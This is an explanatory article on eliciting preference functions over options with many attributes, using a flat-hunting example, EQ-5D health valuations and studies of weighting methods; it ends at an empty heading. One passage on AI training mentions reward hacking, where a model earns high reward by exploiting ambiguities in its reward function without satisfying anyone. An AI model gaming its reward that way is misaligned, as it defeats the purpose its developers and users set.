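# Eliciting preferences over options with many attributes: points scores and pairwise comparisons

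## What a preference function is and how people's answers supply one

A preference function is a rule that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Governments use such rules to compare bids for public contracts, health authorities have used them to rank treatments and patients, and AI developers use them to train language models. Economists mostly call the rule a utility function, decision analysts a value function, and AI researchers a reward function. The numbers have to come from people, but few people have them ready. The two main ways to get them are to have people write the function down themselves, as points, or to have them choose between options two at a time while a statistical model estimates the points that fit their choices.

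A small example will serve throughout. A program picks flats for a tenant, and the listings give four facts about each flat.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Monthly rent | €800, €1,000, €1,200, €1,400 |
| Commute | 15, 30, 45 minutes |
| Floor | ground, middle, top |
| Lift | yes, no |

Rent, commute, floor and lift are attributes, the features on which the options differ. The values an attribute can take are its levels, so rent has four levels and the lift has two. An option is one thing to rank, described by one level from each attribute. A top-floor flat without a lift, at €1,000 a month and 30 minutes from work, is one of the 72 options that can be formed from the table. The same terms apply to more serious choices. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, a 2025 survey, the options were hypothetical treatments for a potentially life-threatening disease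 and the attributes were the outcomes of treatment.

A function u represents a person's preferences if, for any two options x and y, u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person finds x at least as good as y (Braziunas and Boutilier, *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, 2012).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives two conditions that a person's preferences must meet for a preference function to represent them. The preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. They must also be transitive, meaning that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, must find x at least as good as z. When the number of options is finite, as with the flats, the two conditions are also enough, because giving each flat a number equal to how many flats it is at least as good as puts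 the flats in the right order.

Real people violate both conditions. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Another is a person offered a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker cannot tell any cup from its neighbour, but clearly prefers the first to the thousandth. No preference function can reproduce either pattern. Because it assigns one number to each outcome, it has to rank the loss of the pyramids against the loss of the panda, or treat them as equally bad, even though the person cannot compare them.

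### Order and strength

A tenant is choosing between two flats, both on the middle floor of a building with a lift. Flat A costs €1,000 and is 45 minutes from the tenant's work. Flat B costs €1,200 and is 15 minutes away. The tenant prefers B. This answer is ordinal information because it gives only the order of the two flats. A function that gives B a 2 and A a 1 fits it, and so does one that gives B a 90 and A a 10. Cardinal information also includes how much better B is. One tenant might switch to A if B's rent went up by €10, and another might still take B at €1,400, but both would prefer B at €1,200.

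Economists long disputed whether anyone can measure strength of preference. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that they had no accurate way of measuring pleasure and should therefore use only the order in which people rank options. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure strength using gambles. The best flat in the table gets the number 1 and the worst gets 0. The tenant then chooses between flat B for certain and a gamble that yields the best flat with some probability and the worst flat otherwise. If the tenant is indifferent when that probability is 0.7, flat B gets the number 0.7.

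A tenant who hates risk will hold out for a better gamble, which raises B's number even though B is no nicer than before. Decision analysts tend to separate how much a person likes an option from their attitude to risk. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for British officials, uses "value function" for preferences between outcomes that are certain, and "utility function" for one that also includes the person's attitude to risk. Differences between scores are meaningful on both kinds of scale, but the zero is arbitrary, as on a Celsius thermometer, so a flat with 60 points is not twice as good as a flat with 30.

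Even a program that only ranks flats needs information about the strength of the tenant's preferences. Suppose the tenant has ranked the four rents and, separately, the three commutes. Those two rankings don't settle whether A or B is better, since A has the lower rent and B has the shorter commute. To decide, the program must weigh €200 a month against 30 minutes of travel, which depends on how much each difference matters to the tenant. The Government Analysis Function's method likewise requires cardinal scores on each attribute, even when the client wants only a ranking.

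According to the same manual, direct ratings of strength have limited repeatability, while answers about order tend to be highly repeatable. The manual presents this as common experience and gives no figures. Asking about order more than once can also provide information about strength. The tenant took B at €1,200. If B is offered again at €1,400 and the tenant now takes A, the two purely ordinal answers together show that cutting the commute by 30 minutes is worth more than €200 a month to this tenant and less than €400.

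### Why a list of answers is not enough

The tenant could instead rank the 72 flats by hand. In lecture notes for a University of Toronto course, Boutilier calls the result the naive representation, a list with a value for each option, such as 1.0 for car 7 and 0.92 for car 15. He considers it impractical when the options are combinations of attributes, because there are too many to list, let alone for a buyer to assess.

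Sometimes the options do not exist yet. A public authority that invites bids may settle its whole scoring scheme, including the weights, before it looks at any bids. The Government Analysis Function points out that direct rating, in which people place each option on a scale, has to wait until all the options are known, so the authority cannot use it to set the scheme in advance.

A preference function avoids this because it takes an option's attribute levels as input, whereas a list uses only its name. When a flat the tenant has never heard of comes on the market, the program looks up its rent, commute and floor and whether it has a lift, then computes a number. That number may not reflect the tenant's preference, because it depends on answers about other flats and on an assumption about how those answers apply to this one.

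### Two procedures

In the first procedure, people write the points. The British manual has the people responsible for the decision agree on the attributes, score each level from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, and give each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its attribute. Suppose the tenant gives rent a weight of 0.5, commute 0.3, and floor and lift 0.1 each. On rent, €1,000 scores 70 and €1,200 scores 40. On commute, 45 minutes scores 0 and 15 minutes scores 100. A middle floor scores 60 and a lift 100. Flat A then gets 35 + 0 + 6 + 10 = 51 points, and flat B gets 20 + 30 + 6 + 10 = 66. At €1,400, the worst rent, B would get 46 and fall behind A, as it should given the tenant's two choices. (Adding up like this is the standard form, and it is not always legitimate.)

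In the second procedure, people choose between pairs of options and never have to think of a number. An analyst then fits a model to the choices, such as the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. Leaving the statistics aside, each choice rules out some of the possible sets of points. Choosing B over A, for example, rules out every set in which €200 of rent outweighs 30 minutes of commuting. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) similarly assumes that the decision maker's true weights lie somewhere in a known set of candidates and uses the answers to pairwise questions to locate them. Real answers contain mistakes, so a single choice that conflicts with a set of points should count as evidence against that set but not rule it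 out.

Kolarova, Dubernet and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing residential location and commuting preferences*, used the second procedure on a question close to the tenant's. They asked 1,169 employed people in Germany to choose six times between two dwellings that differed in cost, size, location and commuting time. In the model they fitted, each euro of monthly cost lowers a dwelling's score by 0.003. Each minute of commuting lowers it by 0.047 for someone who travels to work every day and by 0.036 for someone who goes in two days a week. The weights can also score flats A and B, which were not in the survey. For a daily commuter, B loses 0.6 for its extra €200 and gains 1.41 for the 30 minutes saved, so B again scores higher.

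The exchange rate between minutes and euros is less precise than its decimals make it look. The published weight for cost has only one significant digit, so a minute of daily commuting could be worth anything from about €13 to €19 a month. Kolarova and colleagues also discarded 22% of their 1,500 respondents for answers that were too fast or implausible, and they found that respondents paid less attention as the survey went on.

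One program can combine the two procedures. *Intelligent Profiling by Example* (Shearin and Lieberman, 2001) describes software that helped people look for rented flats in Boston. Users could drag any feature of a sample flat into one of twelve slots, six for likes and six for dislikes, with heavier weights towards the left, which amounts to giving features points. Users who tired of this could press a button, look at two sample flats and pick one, and the program would fill up to three more slots with features that only the chosen flat had. This inference is crude, because when someone picks a flat for its parking space, the program may also record a liking for its dishwasher. But the program put the new entries in the lighter slots, where the user could see and move them.

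### What to ask of the result

A tenant with a bad preference function wastes a few viewings but can still say no to the flat. Much of that protection is lost in training an AI system, because the training process pushes the system towards whatever scores well, whether or not people want it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that several of the best-known training methods share the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well enough for developers to optimise it. A Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences lists reward hacking among the open problems, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting ambiguities in the function without satisfying anyone. The book's central idea is that developers should learn objectives from human feedback instead of specifying them by hand. It does not claim that this solves the problem,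 since someone must still decide whose preferences to learn and when to override them.

A good preference function has to agree with what people want, be checkable, and cover every case the machine will have to handle. A function can easily meet two of these requirements and fail badly on the third. For example, a rule that ranks flats by rent alone, cheapest first, covers all 72 flats, and anyone can check it. But it doesn't agree with what people want, because it ranks an €800 top-floor flat with no lift, 45 minutes from work, ahead of every flat at €1,000.

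Agreement is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because people find out what they want as they go. Shearin and Lieberman took human estate agents as their model for this reason. A customer asks for two bedrooms at about $1,500, the agent suggests a flat, and the customer says, "What about my dog?" No function of rent, commute, floor and lift can separate flats that allow dogs from those that don't, however carefully the tenant sets the points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers and psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, in which case there may be no settled preference for the function to match. People who have settled preferences may not arrive at them by weighing attributes. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues argue that standard methods of elicitation often miss the rules of thumb behind people's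 decisions. A tenant who refuses to look at anything above €1,200 is not trading rent against commute at all, though a model can still fit weights to that tenant's choices.

Weights are easier to check when people assigned the points themselves. The tenant can see that rent carries half the weight, and can object. The tenant has less to go on when challenging weights estimated by a fitted model, and the Government Analysis Function warns that numbers derived from paired judgments can be harder to explain.

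That leaves coverage, which is harder than it looks. A formula in four attributes returns a number for all 72 flats, but Shearin and Lieberman found 21 features that landlords commonly listed in Boston rental advertisements.

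## How the number of cases multiplies with each attribute

Even if each of those 21 features is either present or absent, they can combine in 2,097,152 ways, because each feature doubles the number of possible flats. The tenant's own table also grows by multiplication. Each of the four rents can go with any of three commutes, which makes 12 combinations. Each of the 12 can go with any of three floors, which makes 36, and each of the 36 can come with or without a lift, which makes 72. A bin is one of these combinations, treated as a single case.

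An extra level adds far fewer bins than an extra attribute. A fifth rent would bring the tenant's total to 90, but a fifth attribute with five levels would bring it to 360. Ten attributes with five levels each have only 50 levels in total but give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 bins. Someone who judged a bin every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 13 years to judge them all.

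### How a written rule comes to need bins

Nobody sets out to write 72 values. The natural way to start is with a separate list of points for each attribute. In the tenant's weighted score, a middle floor was worth 6 points and a lift 10. Suppose a top floor is worth 10 and a ground floor 0. A top-floor flat then beats a ground-floor flat by 10 points even when neither building has a lift. The tenant has a bad knee and objects that a top floor is worth having only with a lift, while on the ground floor the lift makes no difference. So the two lists give way to a table:

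| Floor | With lift | Without lift |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 16 | 6 |
| Top | 20 | 0 |

This is an interaction, meaning that the value of one attribute's level depends on the level of another. No pair of separate lists can reproduce the table, because a list adds the same points for a lift on every floor, but here a lift is worth 0, 10 or 20 points depending on the floor.

The tenant then says that stairs are harder after a 45-minute journey than after a 15-minute one. The table now needs a version for each commute time, which makes 18 entries. If the tenant will also put up with stairs for a rent of €800 but not for €1,400, it needs a version for each rent too, and all 72 values have to be written out. Each remark is reasonable, but each multiplies the number of entries by the number of levels in the attribute it adds.

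Points scoring can cover all 72 flats with four separate lists, which have 12 entries between them, so nobody has to look at individual bins. The bins appear when the scoring scheme lets attributes interact. Adding separate scores avoids them but ignores interactions, so this tenant's scores give a ground-floor flat 10 points for a lift its occupant will never use. The next section sets out the conditions under which a person's preferences allow separate lists. Pairwise comparisons have the same problem, because a model that lets every attribute interact has just as many unknown numbers when an analyst estimates them from choices, and more unknowns generally require more comparisons.

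### Bands and their edges

Rent, commuting time and age can take any value in a range, so someone also has to divide them into bins before a table can include them.

Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, calculated average health scores by age, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Analysts use such averages as the background level of health when they model a treatment's effects. The average is 0.869 for people aged 55 to 64, 0.855 for those aged 65 to 74, and 0.812 from 75 onwards. If a model uses these bands directly, a person's score stays at 0.869 for ten years, drops by 0.014 on their 65th birthday, and then stays the same until it drops by 0.043 on their 75th, which is not how anyone's health changes. With separate figures for each sex, the score at 65 drops by 0.029 for a man and rises by 0.002 for a woman.

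Those jumps are small, but a points rule can easily produce large ones. Suppose the tenant's rent levels stand for bands, with one ending at €1,000 and the next at €1,200. A flat at €1,000 gets 35 points for its rent and a flat at €1,001 gets 20. The extra euro lowers the score by 15 points, half as much as going from a 15-minute commute to a 45-minute one.

Narrower bands make the jumps smaller but increase the number of bins. Steps of €50 between €800 and €1,400 give 13 rents and 234 bins, and steps of one euro give 601 rents and 10,818 bins. Where the values come from data, narrower bands also leave less evidence in each bin. Cheng and colleagues based their newer figures on 7,169 respondents. Seven age bands and two sexes divide them into 14 groups, the smallest of which has 248 people. Dividing them further by the five levels of neighbourhood deprivation would leave about 100 people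 per group on average, and some groups would have far fewer.

A formula removes the jump between bins without adding more bins. For example, the score can fall in a straight line from 35 points at €1,000 to 20 points at €1,200, so that each extra euro lowers the score by 0.075 points. This assumes that every euro in that range matters equally, which is usually easier to believe than that only the 1,001st matters.

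### How many numbers someone has to supply

Counting bins slightly overstates the work, because adding the same amount to every flat's score changes no comparison between flats. Someone filling in a full table can set one flat at 0 and supply the other 71 values. For an additive score, they can set one level of each attribute at 0, leaving 3 numbers for rent, 2 for commute, 2 for floor and 1 for the lift, or 8 in all.

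A score that allows every pair of attributes to interact falls between these extremes. The floor-and-lift table has six entries. A constant, two numbers for floor and one for the lift account for four of them, so the interaction adds two. In general, a pair adds the product of its two level counts, each reduced by 1: 6 for rent and commute, 6 for rent and floor, 3 for rent and lift, 4 for commute and floor, 2 for commute and lift, and 2 for floor and lift. These 23 numbers and the original 8 make 31, besides the constant. The other 40 numbers in the full table describe interactions among three or four attributes.

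| Form of score | The tenant's flats | Ten attributes with five levels each |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 8 | 40 |
| Every two-way interaction | 31 | 760 |
| Full table | 71 | 9,765,624 |

But the tenant doesn't need every two-way interaction. If only floor and lift interact, 10 numbers are enough. The models in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* use this idea, adding up values from small tables, one for each group of attributes that interact. Braziunas and Boutilier tried their procedure on a problem with 26 attributes and found it fast enough to use with a person answering questions.

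When small tables share an attribute, reading one of them alone can give the tenant's preferences backwards. Suppose one table covers floor and lift, and another covers floor and rent. Taking 15 points off every top-floor entry in the first table and adding 15 to every top-floor entry in the second would leave each flat's total the same. But the first table would now put a top floor with a lift at 5 points, below the ground floor at 10, even though the tenant prefers the top floor with a lift.

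Additive scores also make the questions easier to answer. People can judge the levels of one attribute without thinking about the others, and then need to assess only two whole options per attribute to put the attributes on a common scale. With ten attributes, that is 20 whole options out of nearly ten million. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), most practical applications use additive scores because they are easier in this way.

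### Health states: valuing thousands from a hundred

Health researchers have faced these numbers for decades, because they want a value for every state of health that a patient might report. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, gave a small example in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992). It described health by physical function, social function, emotional well-being, pain and cognitive ability, each at three levels, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. The office considered it burdensome to ask people about all 243, and pointed out that the answers would not show how people weigh the attributes. It also noted that researchers can often discard some states as implausible, such as severe pain with no physical, social or cognitive limitation. That saves very little. Only three of the 243 states fit the description, one for each level of emotional well-being.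 (The Quality of Well-Being scale, which Oregon adapted for its ranking of treatments, has 945 combinations.)

On the EQ-5D questionnaire, patients report their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each of these five attributes, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible health states. The newer EQ-5D-5L has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125. Analysts multiply a state's value by the time a patient spends in it to get quality-adjusted life years. NICE, which advises England's health service on new treatments, uses these to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost.

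The levels of a questionnaire are bands too. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) point out in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that no state has a value between 0.883 and 1 in the UK scores for the older version. A patient with a slight problem therefore had to report either perfect health or a state valued at least 0.117 lower. Cheng and colleagues found that 59.6% of English adults reported no problems on the older version in 2014, and 44.6% on the newer one in 2017. These were different people in different years, but the fall is what one would expect from finer levels. The finer levels also multiplied the number of states by about 13.

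Researchers ask the public to value only a few of the states. The interviewer offers a choice between ten years in a described state and a shorter life in full health. Someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten years in the state gives it a value of 0.7. A variant of the question covers states that people consider worse than being dead, with values down to −1. Studies in many countries use the same 86 states, and *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the 'Lite' Protocol* explains how the standard design arranges them in ten blocks of ten. Each block has the worst state, one state with a single mild problem, and eight states that appear in no other block. Each of about a thousand people values one block.

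In *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) planned to add 16 states to the 86 for the newest UK scores. Earlier evidence had shown that valuing more states improved a model's predictions, whereas collecting more answers about each state did not. The 102 states are about 3% of the 3,125, and an additive model estimates values for the rest. The model has 20 deductions, one for each level below "no problems" on each of the five attributes. A state's value is 1 minus the deductions for its five levels. A state with slight mobility problems and moderate pain gets the deduction for each, whether or not anyone in the study valued that combination.

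Critics of an earlier score for England had objected that 86 states were too few and could not reveal interactions. Rowen and colleagues replied that the share of states covered doesn't matter as long as the chosen states are enough to estimate the model. That is correct if the model is right. They also said that they knew of no evidence that interactions between levels were necessary, and that estimating all of them would take an unmanageable number of states. But a score with every two-way interaction would have 180 numbers, which answers about 102 states cannot determine, however many people answer. A study with this design therefore can't show that such interactions are absent.

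Other studies help somewhat, but they don't agree. *International comparison of experience-based health state values at the population level* reports that earlier attempts to add interactions had mixed success in improving the fit, and that the extra terms need more data and are harder to interpret. In England, Feng, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, fitted models with and without interactions to answers from 996 people. The score that Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) published from the same answers, in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, has 20 numbers. Researchers can also choose states that let them look for interactions. For the SF-6D, another health questionnaire, an additive model needed at least 49 states, and *A Spanish value set for the SF-6D based on the SF-12 v1* used 78 so that possible interactions could also be estimated.

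The older UK scores show that an interaction can be included with a single extra number. They deduct 0.269 from any state with at least one attribute at its worst level, on top of the separate deductions for each attribute. This deduction applies only once, so extreme pain lowers the score by less when the patient already has an extreme problem with mobility. Covering all ten pairs of attributes, at three levels each, would have needed 40 additional numbers. But the single term is coarse, since Biz and colleagues count 211 of the 243 states as receiving the same deduction, and 210 of those have values below 0.5.

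*A Comparison of Iran and UK EQ-5D-3L Value Sets* reports the errors of two formulas for the older questionnaire, each fitted to ratings of the same 42 states. The UK formula's values differed from the observed averages by 0.041 on average and 0.086 at most. The Iranian formula's values differed by 0.074 on average and 0.216 at most, which is a large error on a scale where full health is 1. These are errors on the states used to fit the formulas, and the errors may be larger for the other 201 states, which no one rated directly.

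Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults, who each valued ten health states, and published the resulting scores in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026). NICE adopted the scores for its standard analyses from 27 August 2026, replacing values from the early 1990s. Anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, while the score for the worst state has barely changed, from −0.594 to −0.567. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes that mobility and self-care count for relatively less and that pain is still the largest concern. It also cautions that changes in the questionnaire and interview method may explain part of the difference, so the new scores may not entirely reflect a change in what people want.

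With a formula, analysts can at least inspect the entire table. In *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, Mumford, Candlish and colleagues computed all 3,125 values and the change in value for each of the 12,500 ways a state can worsen by one level on one attribute. None of these worsenings raises a state's value under the new scores, but 1,425 do under the conversion method that NICE had been using. For an additive score, the same check takes only 20 comparisons, because each one-level worsening on an attribute has the same effect whatever the other four levels are.

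Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new scores. For the 17 cancer treatments, the estimated health gain rose by 12.5% on average. For the 11 non-cancer treatments that improved life without lengthening it, the gain fell by 37.5% and the cost per quality-adjusted life year rose by 61.4%.

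## Giving each attribute its own points, and when that is legitimate

The EQ-5D scores and the tenant's first scoring scheme both give each attribute its own points and then add them up. Writing such a score takes five steps:

1. Choose the attributes. Together they should cover whatever could change the tenant's mind, and no concern should appear twice.
2. Fix each attribute's range, from its worst level to its best. Rent runs from €1,400 to €800.
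3. Score the levels from 0 to 100, so that a level whose worth is halfway between the worst and the best gets 50. The tenant's scores of 40 for €1,200 and 70 for €1,000 mean that the first €200 off the highest rent is worth more than the next €200.
4. Weight the attributes. The tenant's weights of 0.5 for rent and 0.3 for commute make the full range of rents worth 50 points and the full range of commutes worth 30.
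5. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.

The first four steps require care. Adding the points also requires the tenant's preferences to have a particular structure, and they won't have it if the tenant has a bad knee.

### The condition for adding

A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person ranks options that differ only in that group the same way, whatever levels the options share on the other attributes. The tenant preferred flat B to flat A when both were on the middle floor of a building with a lift. If rent and commute are preferentially independent of floor and lift, the tenant must still prefer B's rent and commute when both flats are on the top floor without a lift. When the condition holds for every group, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

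Every additive score implies this condition, because two flats on the same floor get the same points for their floor, and those points cancel when the program compares the flats. The economist Gérard Debreu proved the converse in 1960. He assumed that at least three attributes matter to the person, that each varies continuously, and that the person's preferences are complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps. If such preferences also satisfy mutual preferential independence, some additive score fits them. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa brought the theorem to decision analysts in their 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. They also showed that checking each pair of attributes against the rest is enough, which means six checks for the tenant. According to Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), the condition often fails and analysts mostly don't check it.

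The tenant with the bad knee prefers the top floor to the ground floor when there is a lift, and the ground floor to the top floor when there isn't. Write f for the points that a score gives to a floor and l for the points it gives for having a lift or not. The two preferences require:

- with a lift, f(top) + l(yes) > f(ground) + l(yes), and therefore f(top) > f(ground);
- without a lift, f(ground) + l(no) > f(top) + l(no), and therefore f(ground) > f(top).

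No numbers satisfy both. Points for rent and commute cannot help, because they cancel too. There are 12 combinations of rent and commute, so a score that puts the top floor first misranks 12 pairs of flats without a lift, and a score that puts the ground floor first misranks 12 pairs with a lift.

The proof uses only the order of the tenant's preferences, so no change of scale can make the points score fit them. A change of scale can sometimes remove milder interactions. Someone who ranks storage units by volume finds an extra metre of height worth more in a unit with a larger floor. But the logarithm of volume is the logarithm of floor area plus the logarithm of height, and it ranks the units in the same order.

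Debreu's theorem does not cover tables with only a few levels, and there an additive score can fail even when each attribute is independent of the other. Take rent and commute alone. The tenant always prefers a lower rent and always prefers a shorter commute. Suppose the tenant would pay €1,200 instead of €1,000 to cut the commute from 30 minutes to 15, and €1,400 instead of €1,200 to cut it from 45 to 30. With r for the rent points and c for the commute points:

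- r(1,200) + c(15) > r(1,000) + c(30)
- r(1,400) + c(30) > r(1,200) + c(45)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the common terms gives r(1,400) + c(15) > r(1,000) + c(45). But the tenant, who took flat B at €1,200, switched to flat A when B's rent rose to €1,400. The tenant therefore preferred €1,000 and 45 minutes to €1,400 and 15 minutes, which contradicts this inequality. The two choices to pay more for a shorter commute and the switch to A are each reasonable, but no separate points for rent and commute can fit all three.

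A linear program can test exactly whether any set of points fits a finite list of choices. An analyst writes each choice as an inequality like these, and the program either finds points that satisfy every inequality or shows that none exist. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022), in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, use this test to decide how complicated a score needs to be. Because people make slips, one failed inequality among hundreds may be due to a hasty answer rather than to the form of the score.

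### Repairing the score

The simplest fix is to treat floor and lift as one attribute with six levels, such as "top floor, no lift", and score it with a single table. This takes 10 numbers instead of 8 and assumes that floor and lift interact only with each other.

Choosing different attributes can work better still. This tenant likes height and dislikes climbing stairs. Every flat starts at 10 points and gains 6 for being on the middle floor or 10 for being on the top. It then loses 10 if the tenant must climb to the middle floor, or 20 if they must climb to the top. These separate points reproduce all six entries in the tenant's table, and the whole score needs only 9 numbers.

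Adding a single joint term to an additive score is sometimes enough. Gilbert and colleagues give an example with four yes-or-no attributes worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, in which an option that has the first three together loses 10 points. No additive score fits the resulting order, but a score with that one penalty added does, using 5 numbers in all. A score with a term for every group of up to three attributes would need 14. Their procedure looks for the smallest sets of terms that fit a person's choices, and it predicts the choice in a new pair only if all of these simplest models make the same prediction.

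Analysts call a sum of small, overlapping tables, like the one Braziunas and Boutilier used, a generalised additive model. Peter Fishburn developed these models in the 1960s. In 1995 Fahiem Bacchus and Adam Grove showed how to use a graph to decide which attributes share a table. The analyst draws a line between any two attributes that interact. Each set of attributes that are all joined to one another then gets its own table, unless it is part of a larger such set. For ten attributes with five levels each, arranged in a chain so that each interacts only with its neighbours, the model needs 184 numbers instead of nearly ten million.

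Fishburn's conditions concern gambles, which makes them stricter than preferential independence. Suppose one gamble offers equal chances of a top-floor flat with a lift and a ground-floor flat without one, and a second offers equal chances of a top-floor flat without a lift and a ground-floor flat with one. Both give the tenant each floor half the time and a lift half the time, so an additive score must value them equally. If the tenant's points also reflect attitudes to risk, the first gamble averages 15 points and the second 5. A generalised additive model requires indifference only between gambles that offer the same chances of every combination within each group of attributes. Someone still has to know the groups, and a score that leaves out an interaction fails in the same way as the tenant's original lists.

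Conditional preference networks, which Boutilier and colleagues described in full in 2004, use no numbers. For each attribute, the tenant ranks the levels, all else being equal, and says which other attributes could change that ranking. Suppose a lift is at least a slight advantage on every floor. The tenant then gives one ranking each for rent, commute and lift, and two for floor (top, middle, ground if there is a lift, and the reverse if there isn't). These five rankings are easy to give, and they put all six combinations of floor and lift in order. The network also makes it easy to find the best possible flat, by settling the lift first and then the floor. But it doesn't record how much more rent the tenant would pay for a shorter commute, so it can't show whether the tenant would prefer flat A or flat B.

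### Three ways to ask for weights

For people whose preferences allow adding, the weights are the hardest part. A weight is an exchange rate between two scales, which differs from what people usually mean by importance. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) gives the example of someone for whom a $20 cut in rent is as good as living 10 miles closer to work. If the cut earns 10 points on the rent scale and the 10 miles earn 50 on the distance scale, rent must have five times the weight of distance, however important the person thinks each one is.

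In point allocation, the tenant divides 100 points among the attributes, so giving rent another point takes one away from another attribute. In direct rating, the tenant rates each attribute's importance separately, say from 0 to 100, and the analyst divides each rating by the total. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, point out that the questions in such methods don't explicitly include the attributes' ranges.

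In swing weighting, the tenant imagines the worst possible flat, at €1,400, 45 minutes away, on the least attractive floor and without a lift, and says which attribute they would most like to move to its best level. Suppose they choose lowering the rent to €800, which gets 100 points. They then score the other improvements relative to that one. If cutting the commute to 15 minutes gets 60, and the best floor and a lift get 20 each, the total is 200, and dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute, and 0.1 each for floor and lift.

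The number a method starts with also affects the answers. In SMART, people give 10 to the least important attribute and work upwards, while in swing weighting they give 100 to the most important and work downwards. Pöyhönen observed that people tend to move in even steps from the starting number. The same person might give four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 with SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 with swing weighting. The top attribute's weight would then be 0.50 with SMART and 0.29 with swing weighting, although the ranking is the same.

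Comparisons of the methods don't all agree. In an Internet experiment reported in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), each participant used five methods on a decision of their own. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the published version of this work found no difference between the weights from direct rating, swing weighting and trade-off questions. (A trade-off question asks, for example, what rent would make a flat with a short commute as good as a cheaper one with a long commute.) The clearest evidence for preferring one method comes from experiments that change an attribute's range.

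### Weights that ignore the range

Suppose the only rents left on the market are €1,000 and €1,200. If the tenant scores the rents again, €1,000 gets 100 points as the best level and €1,200 gets 0 as the worst. The two rents were 30 points apart on the old scale, so rent's weight should fall to 30% of its old value, from 0.5 to 0.15. Rescaling all four weights to add up to 1 then gives rent 0.23 and commute 0.46.

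But the tenant may feel that rent is still half of what matters and leave its weight at 0.5. Flat A then gets 50 points for its rent and none for its commute, while flat B gets 30 for its commute and none for its rent. The program picks A, although the tenant prefers B at €1,200.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make the adjustment. They analysed answers from 20 students, who weighted six attributes of apartments, including rent, distance to work and yearly break-ins, and six attributes of sites for a gas plant. The experimenters then changed one range in each problem, such as from 0–20 break-ins to 0–15, and the students weighted the attributes again. The experimenters had told them to take ranges into account. Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and 5 stayed the same. The weights typically needed to change only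 slightly, so ordinary inconsistency in the students' answers might have hidden some real adjustment.

A second experiment made the change in range hard to miss. Students saw three cars that differed in weight and fuel economy. Fuel economy ran from 10 to 30 miles per gallon and counted for twice as much as weight. The experimenters then doubled the range to 20–60, which should have raised the ratio of the importance weights from 2:1 to 4:1. They asked 34 students whether the importance weights should change, and 24 said no while 5 gave the right answer. They told another 35 students that the importance weights should change, but only 7 moved them in the right direction.

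Later studies mostly found that people adjust their weights too little, rather than not at all. In 1993 Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that people adjusted too little under both methods tested. The shortfall was smaller when the researchers derived the weights by regression than when people gave ratios directly. Von Nitzsch and Weber measured adjustment on an index where 0 means none and 1 means the correct amount. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists their results as ranging from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, but says elsewhere in the article that the adjustment is "typically half" of what it should be.

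The type of question used to elicit weights makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. On the same index, Monat reports 0.12 for direct importance weights, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. Swing or trade-off questions are therefore better for building a score, though the answers can still be expected to fall short.

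Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance. Monat would use that range by asking people for the best and worst levels they can realistically imagine, fixing the scale there, and letting them give plain importance weights. In an experiment with 42 people, two of the cars differed by $100 in price, and the cheaper one was no better on anything else. With swing weights and a scale that covered only the cars on offer, 14% of the scores put the cheaper car ahead, compared with none with the wider scale. Monat designed the cars to expose this weakness and decided in advance which ranking was correct. Even so, fixing wide ranges before the options arrive is practical because the weights don't need to change every time the cheapest flat goes off the market.

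### Splitting an attribute

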